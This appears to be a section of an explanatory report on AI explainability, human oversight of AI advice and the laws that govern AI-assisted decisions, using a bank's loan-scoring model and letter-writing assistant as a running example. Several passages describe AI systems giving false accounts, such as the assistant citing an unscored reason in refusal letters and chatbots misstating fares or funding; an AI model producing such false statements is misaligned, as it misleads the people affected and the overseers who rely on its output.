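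One reply is that a fault in a model affects more people than a fault in a person. A bank officer with an odd prejudice against people who move house affects only their own applicants, but a bank may apply one model to everybody. Sánchez describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors hadn't recognised how bad it was, partly because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

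That is a good reason to test models more strictly than people, and models are also easier to test. It is a weaker reason to demand explanations, because the hospitals could have found the problem by counting missed cases.

The other reply is about moral accountability. An applicant can ask a bank officer to defend a refusal. If the bank replaces the officer's judgement with a score nobody can explain, the applicant loses part of that exchange, however accurate the score is. Zerilli and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest where accuracy matters most to the person affected, as in a cancer diagnosis, and weaker for a refused applicant who wants to dispute the reasons.

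### Checking a product without explaining it

Generative AI has an advantage here because some of its outputs can be checked without knowing how they were produced. Mathematics is the clearest example. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

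A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether the steps came from a mathematician, a model or a lucky guess. A person still has to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one people wanted to prove. For the other 400 or so papers, mathematicians have to read the arguments, but they don't need to know why the model tried a particular approach.

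Other outputs allow less complete checks:

| Output | What people can check | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A proof in computer-checkable form | Every step, using software | Whether it proves the statement people had in mind |
| A program with tests | The cases that the tests cover | Other cases, such as an appeal deadline that falls on 29 February |
| The bank's refusal letter | Each factual claim, against the application and the list of scored facts | Whether the stated reason was the main one, if the scoring model is unreadable |
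| A default risk of 0.41 for one applicant | Whether the eleven facts are correct | Whether 0.41 was the right estimate |

Even the loan's eventual outcome can't show whether the applicant's default score of 0.41 was right. If the applicant got the loan and repaid it, the score could still be correct, because 59 of every 100 applicants with that risk are expected to repay. The bank can check such scores only in groups, by seeing whether about 410 of every 1,000 borrowers with a score near 0.41 default. For an individual score, it has to rely on the model's record or on an explanation.

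Generative AI is at least as opaque as analytic AI, but some of its errors are easier to catch, so the usual view that it is harder to oversee is only partly right. A reviewer can spot a false statement about an address more easily than a bad estimate of risk. This advantage disappears when the generated text contains a judgement that nobody can check, such as "this applicant seems unreliable".

### How well people catch wrong advice

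A check is useful only if somebody carries it out. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite information that contradicts it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

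| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. A missing warning can have a similar effect. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, median detection fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI had missed. Nor did training fully protect people in a third experiment, where doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately after receiving wrong advice. (There was no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.)

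These experiments probably exaggerate how often automation bias does harm, because researchers planted many more errors than a good system makes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of the 5,264 readings (0.6%) and improved in more. People may also be reacting to advice in general, since another study that Sánchez cites found that wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert.

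Reviewers can also lose the skills they need for the job. When working without AI, experienced doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered only three months before and three months after the change and wasn't randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the fall.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

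Most experiments haven't found that reviewers are better at spotting bad answers when they can see why a system reached them. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested the idea with a current language model. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Everyone saw advice from GPT-5.1, which was right in exactly 75% of cases. Half of the participants also got its explanations. A participant's overall accuracy is

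$$\text{accuracy} = 0.75\,a + 0.25\,b$$

where $a$ is the share of correct advice the participant accepts and $b$ the share of wrong advice the participant rejects. Explanations raised $a$ from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not significantly change $b$, which went from 40.0% to 37.7%. Accuracy therefore rose by about three percentage points, but only because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Even the best group, at 66.9%, did worse than it would have done by always following the advice.

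Half of the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. They accepted correct advice more often than the other participants (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). If the AI had been right less than about 55% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have made their decisions worse. Participants were most swayed when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

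*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations didn't change people's accuracy, but that people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. In a study of clinicians that *AI Consilium* cites, visual explanations didn't remove the harm done by systematically biased advice.

Citations may not protect readers from a model's errors, even though readers can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where none of the sources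 seemed to support the model, and in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the model convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

Some explanations do help. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on human oversight, describes an experiment in which more people noticed that an algorithm was biased after receiving a simple explanation of how it worked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises another in which people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. In both cases the explanation gave people something they could recognise as wrong, which a convincing argument for a wrong answer doesn't do. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate, but this may be true of only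 some kinds of explanation.

Reviewers may not act on a problem even when they can see it. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 bankers and human resources staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some worked alone, some with an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the last group that following the AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

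Participants agreed with the AI about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so they were not obeying it blindly. EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission's account of the project, says that they largely ignored the advice. They also had their own preferences, such as favouring applicants from their own country, so a human reviewer could introduce bias into a fair system's results as well as fail to correct an unfair system.

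### Rules that put a person in the loop

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

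Reviewers sometimes prevent harm, so the evidence doesn't show that oversight is useless. But it supports putting the burden of proof where Green puts it. Walter's brief adds that American judges have often overruled algorithmic recommendations in ways that hurt defendants, so the right to overrule a system isn't proof of good oversight.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the company and its technology.

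In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its operator to take over, 0.2 seconds before the collision. Blaming the operator for failing to react in that time would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone. The operator did have a duty to watch the road during the preceding 20 minutes, but people's attention predictably drifts when a machine is doing the work, and the company had designed a job that depended on constant attention.

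Wood and Rebera list several reasons why a person "in the loop" may not be in control. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every step, may be too slow to intervene, or may trust the machine too much. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018, which Lang and colleagues summarise:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and interests.
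- **Tracing:** people can trace that behaviour back to at least one person who understands the system and its moral significance.

The second condition's strictness depends on what "understands" means. If someone has to know how the network computes its answers, no large language model is under meaningful human control. If they only have to know what the system can do, where it tends to fail and what harm that would cause, a manager with good test results could qualify. The weaker reading seems more reasonable, since people control cars without being able to explain the engine. It still rules out a manager who has never asked how the system fails.

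### The officer who approves the letter

The bank can test whether the letters give the real reasons for refusals without examining the network's internal workings. It can take an application that it refused mainly because of debts, change the file so that missed payments are the main reason, and generate new letters. If the stated reason changes to missed payments, the assistant is responding to the actual reason for the refusal. It isn't if the letters still cite the applicant's address, even if an officer signs them.

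Suppose the officer reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 105 give the address as the reason. If the officer catches 40% of those 105, about the rate at which participants in Mishra and colleagues' study rejected wrong advice, the bank would still send 63 false letters. The real number could be much higher or lower, because comparing a letter with a list is a different task from judging the price of a car. The bank could find out by secretly mixing 50 letters with known errors into the officer's work and intercepting any the officer approves, so that none are sent. Green wants this kind of evidence, and the test would assess the officer's working conditions as much as the officer.

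Software could compare the stated reason with the list of scored facts and stop all 105. Wood and Rebera describe human judgement as a finite resource, and the bank would waste it on a comparison that a simple program does better. The officer is more useful for catching what the program would miss, such as a cheerful letter to someone whose application mentions a recent death in the family.

The officer also confirms the refusal itself, but has less to review there. The officer can check that the income is correct and that the missed payments don't belong to another customer with the same name, and may know something relevant that isn't among the eleven facts. But an officer who sees one score at a time can't tell whether 0.41 should have been 0.25. Only someone who compares thousands of scores with what borrowers later did, such as one of the bank's analysts, could discover that the model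 is too harsh on a particular group. If the bank leaves that job to the officer, the officer will approve scores without being able to question them, and may still be blamed when one turns out to be indefensible.

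## What the law requires when no full explanation exists

The law imposes duties even when engineers can't fully explain an output. Some laws require a lender to give refused applicants its reasons, others require companies to take precautions and keep records, and others make somebody pay for harm even if nobody can show how the system caused it. The rules vary by country, so suppose the bank lends to customers in the European Union (EU) and the United States.

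### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it significantly affects them, as the refusal of a loan does. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person contest the decision and have a human review it. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

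The main ruling on those words is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) issued on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain personal data equally, but the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

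In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency owed CK a better explanation. The agency provided nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. CK went to a second court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

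The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every step in the calculation is enough. The court also held that complex operations don't relieve a company of this duty.

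The ruling doesn't require a company to disclose its full algorithm or explain what happens inside a neural network. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how much different data would have changed the result. For the applicant whose risk came out at 0.23 on the two-fact scorecard, that could be "with one missed payment instead of two, we would have approved your loan". A bank can produce the same kind of statement for a network nobody can interpret by changing one input and running the model again.

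A company also can't refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrets. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

These rules concern automated decisions, but having a loan officer confirm each refusal may not do much to exempt the bank. According to a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the same court held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. An officer who approves every score without being able to question it adds little human judgement, so a court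 could well treat the bank's refusals as automated too.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act avoids this difficulty because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help. Under *Article 86*, someone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

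It is unclear whether an applicant can use Article 86 yet. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed that section in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems in service before the new date, unless their design changes significantly after that. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act except its prohibitions and a later deadline for systems that public authorities use. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

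### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under the act's Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the relevant rule, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored and to include every principal reason. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

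The interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, and these can disagree. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. The applicant whose risk came out at 0.23 had more missed payments than average but lower debts. Compared with people who just passed, it is the other way round. The table shows how much each factor adds to the log-odds of default (all the averages are invented):

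| Comparison group | Missed payments | Debts | Reason to give |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants (on average one missed payment, debts at 60% of income) | +0.5 | −0.4 | Missed payments |
| Applicants who just passed (on average 2.4 missed payments, debts at 20% of income) | −0.2 | +0.4 | Debts |

Both methods are acceptable, so two lenders with the same scorecard could give this applicant different reasons. Either reason would be somewhat useful, because a modest improvement in either factor would have been enough for approval. A cautious lender could give both, since the CFPB discourages only lists of more than four reasons.

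A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender has to estimate each factor's importance with a method such as Shapley values. Under the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, lenders may not use a model if that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own methods is no defence. Lenders that rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which the CFPB warned might be impossible for some models.

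The bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register (2025) notice that covered 67 guidance documents, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). It gave general reasons for the withdrawals. It wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It added that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

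The duty to state reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The bureau rewrote other parts of Regulation B in April 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists changes to the rules on discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but none to the statement of reasons. NCLC also advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

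*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, an article in the trade publication National Mortgage Professional, reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, largely restating its position for lenders that use machine learning. The article may have confused this circular with Circular 2022-03, which has a similar number and content, but a lender's obligations are the same either way.

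### Whether the scores and the letter would comply

| Duty | The scorecard | A neural scoring model | The letter about addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, if the refusal counts as automated | Yes, if the bank explains it in plain words | Probably, if the bank tests which changes would have altered the result | No |
| Article 86, once it covers the bank's system | Yes | Probably | No |
| US reasons for refusal | Yes | Only if the bank can show that its stated reasons are accurate | No |

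The scorecard is the easy case, although even here the bank can't simply send the formula to an applicant in the EU. (It is debatable whether so simple a formula counts as an AI system under the AI Act. If it doesn't, Article 86 doesn't apply to it.)

A bank that uses a neural scoring model will find the American rule harder to meet than the European ones. It can test which changes would have reversed a refusal, but to name the principal reasons it has to rank the factors. If two reasonable attribution methods put different factors at the top, the bank will struggle to show that it has named the right ones. It could avoid the problem by using a readable model.

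The letter fails under all three laws because address isn't among the facts the model scored. It makes no difference that a language model wrote it. Regulation B protects a lender that sends its notice through a third party if the lender gave that party accurate information and had reasonable procedures to prevent errors. This protection appears among the rules for applications that reach lenders through intermediaries, so it is unlikely to cover software the bank runs itself. The bank would fail the first condition anyway, because the officer gave the assistant the application and the decision but not the reason.

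None of these laws requires the bank to explain how the word "address" got into the letter. If the bank's software takes the reason from the scoring model and the assistant writes only the sentences around it, the letter can comply even though nobody can explain the assistant's choice of words.

### Duties of care and record

Most of the AI Act regulates what companies do before anything goes wrong. For high-risk systems, the main duties are:

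- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically while it runs (Article 12), and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 26).
- **Transparency towards deployers.** The provider must make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks (Article 13).
- **Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it (Article 14), and the deployer must assign this work to people with the competence, training and authority to do it (Article 26).

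A bank could comply with all of these requirements without being able to explain why a particular score was 0.41. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the experiments on human review suggest that awareness may not be enough.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. During the delay, European credit applicants have to rely on older laws for protection against a badly tested scoring model.

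The writing assistant is probably not high-risk, because it drafts letters and doesn't assess creditworthiness. The bank would have to log the scoring model's activity, for example, but not the prompt that produced a false account of the bank's decision. This is awkward, since the letter may be the only part of the process the applicant sees.

Some lighter duties do apply to generative AI. The transparency rules in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. People must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. The Omnibus gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. A deployer must disclose that AI wrote a text only if it publishes the text to inform people about matters of public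 interest, so this duty doesn't cover a refusal letter. The applicant also needs to know whether the letter is true, and a mark would show only where it came from.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the outside company whose language model the bank uses, have had their own duties since 2 August 2025. Those whose models were already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The developers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training content, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks. They don't have to explain individual outputs, so the bank is entitled to learn that the model sometimes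 invents reasons, but not why it did so in this case.

### Liability without an explanation

Someone who sues over a defective product normally has to prove that it was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. That can be impossible if nobody understands how the product works. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes these things easier to prove. It applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

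Suppose that an app uses a neural network to recommend insulin doses, and one of its users falls into a coma after taking the recommended dose. Under the directive, a claim could go like this:

1. The user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the dose and a hospital report.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.
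3. If the company fails to disclose this evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective.
4. If the company does disclose it, but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the user has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the coma, is likely. The court must then presume what the user can't prove.
5. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the user entered the wrong weight.

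At the fourth step, the lack of an explanation disadvantages the company rather than the user. The user could ask an expert to run the same version of the app on 1,000 similar patients. If the app recommended dangerous doses for 60 of them, that would be good evidence of a defect, even if nobody could say which calculation went wrong.

Under the directive, the company can defend itself by arguing that the fault was undiscoverable only if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge made discovery impossible. A fault that shows up in 1,000 test cases is discoverable even if nobody can explain it. The company also can't avoid liability by arguing that the fault came from a later update within its control, or by excluding liability in its terms of use.

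None of this would help the refused applicant, because the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a refused loan or the time an applicant wastes because of a false letter. It is also unclear whether the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot, because its introductory text excludes information as such from the definition of a product. A court would have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software or merely wrong information.

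In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output, and it wasn't limited to injury and property damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The applicant can still claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, or sue under national law.

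California has taken a narrower approach. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out one version of the responsibility-gap argument in civil cases. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else shares the fault, and the claimant still has to prove the case.

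### Generated statements in court

Courts have decided several cases about false statements by chatbots. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. This was wrong, as another page of the airline's website showed, and Air Canada refused the refund.

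In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. It could decide this without asking why the chatbot had produced an inaccurate answer.

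In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court dismissed a defamation claim against the developer of ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon established that this was untrue and never published it. The court found that Walters hadn't shown negligence, that he had suffered no loss, and that a reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors.

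Both decisions depended on whether someone reasonably believed the statement, what care the company had taken and what harm followed. Neither judge had to know what happened inside a network. The bank's letter is closer to Moffatt's case. It carries no warning and concerns the bank's own decision, so the applicant has good reason to believe it. But the applicant would have to show a loss to win damages for a misleading statement, as Moffatt could. Someone who ignored the letter and borrowed elsewhere on the same terms might have little to claim.

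Such decisions are a weak basis for predicting later ones. A small-claims tribunal doesn't set binding precedents, and the Georgia court relied heavily on the facts of one conversation. Courts elsewhere may be stricter with developers. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI because its chatbot Grok had generated a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

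### The duty and the evidence in different hands

A company that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), point out that an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and people controlled by different organisations. Companies often record what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the instructions, the documents it retrieved, or the thresholds that shaped the result.

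Suppose an applicant complains in June about a March letter, and the outside company replaced its model in April. The bank has the letter but can no longer generate 1,000 drafts under the same conditions. If it also failed to save its standing instructions, it can't tell whether its own wording or the old model was at fault. A useful record would include the full prompt, the model version, the temperature, the draft and the officer's changes. Storing these costs little, but the bank has to start before anyone complains.

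This loss of evidence may matter less to the applicant than it seems, because the bank can still see that the letter is false and correct it. It matters more in a dispute between the bank and its supplier over who should pay.

An applicant is worse off when the score comes from another company. CK dealt with a phone company, but the credit agency had the data and the method. The SCHUFA ruling helps because it lets the person demand an explanation from the agency. Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer, which may know only the scores that a purchased model produces. The provider's instructions under Article 13 should help, but they are too general to explain why a particular applicant scored 0.41.

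The deployer also cannot easily compel a supplier to help. The Product Liability Directive's disclosure rules apply only once somebody has sued, and only for the kinds of damage the directive covers. Otherwise the bank depends on its contract, which could require the supplier to announce changes, keep old versions available for a year and help with complaints. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI company.

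### Whether legal explanations inform anyone

An explanation can satisfy the law and still tell a loan applicant almost nothing. A lender in the United States may give only "length of residence" as its reason for refusing a loan. A bank in the EU that has to say what would have changed its decision can choose among many true statements, including useless ones such as "with twice your income, we would have approved the loan". Even a good explanation helps only people with the time and knowledge to act on it. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in 2017 that a right to explanation could therefore become a "transparency fallacy", a legal remedy that few people can use.

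CK's case supports the warning. The phrase "equal weighting" sounded informative but explained nothing. CK was still in court more than five years after winning her first ruling in October 2019. The contract was worth €10 a month, and most people would have found another phone company instead of pursuing the case.

Defenders of these duties can reply that a short reason only needs to be specific enough for the applicant to notice that something is wrong, even if it describes the model poorly. When Congress required reasons in 1976, it expected applicants to benefit from learning, for example, that a recent change of job had counted against them, according to legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Somebody who hasn't changed jobs would then know that the lender had made a mistake. The applicant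 who has lived in the same flat for nine years can dispute "changes of address" immediately, but would have nothing specific to dispute in "you did not meet our criteria".

The duty also affects lenders before they refuse anyone. In its withdrawn circular, the CFPB noted American courts' reasoning that lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. A bank that has to name its principal reasons also has a motive to choose a model that lets it identify them, even if no applicant reads the letter closely.

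This reply works well when the applicant can recognise that a reason is false, but fails when the false reason is plausible. If the letter gives the applicant's income as the reason when the size of the loan mattered most, the applicant can't tell, and may spend a year trying to earn more. Only somebody with access to the scoring model can find that error, by rerunning a sample of refused applications and comparing the results with the reasons in the letters.

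A data protection authority in the EU can demand the information for such a check, and under the CJEU's ruling on trade secrets, a company can't withhold it. In the United States, much depends on whether regulators choose to investigate. The CFPB said in the notice withdrawing its circular that it would limit its enforcement to what the law strictly requires and leave more of it to other federal agencies and the states.
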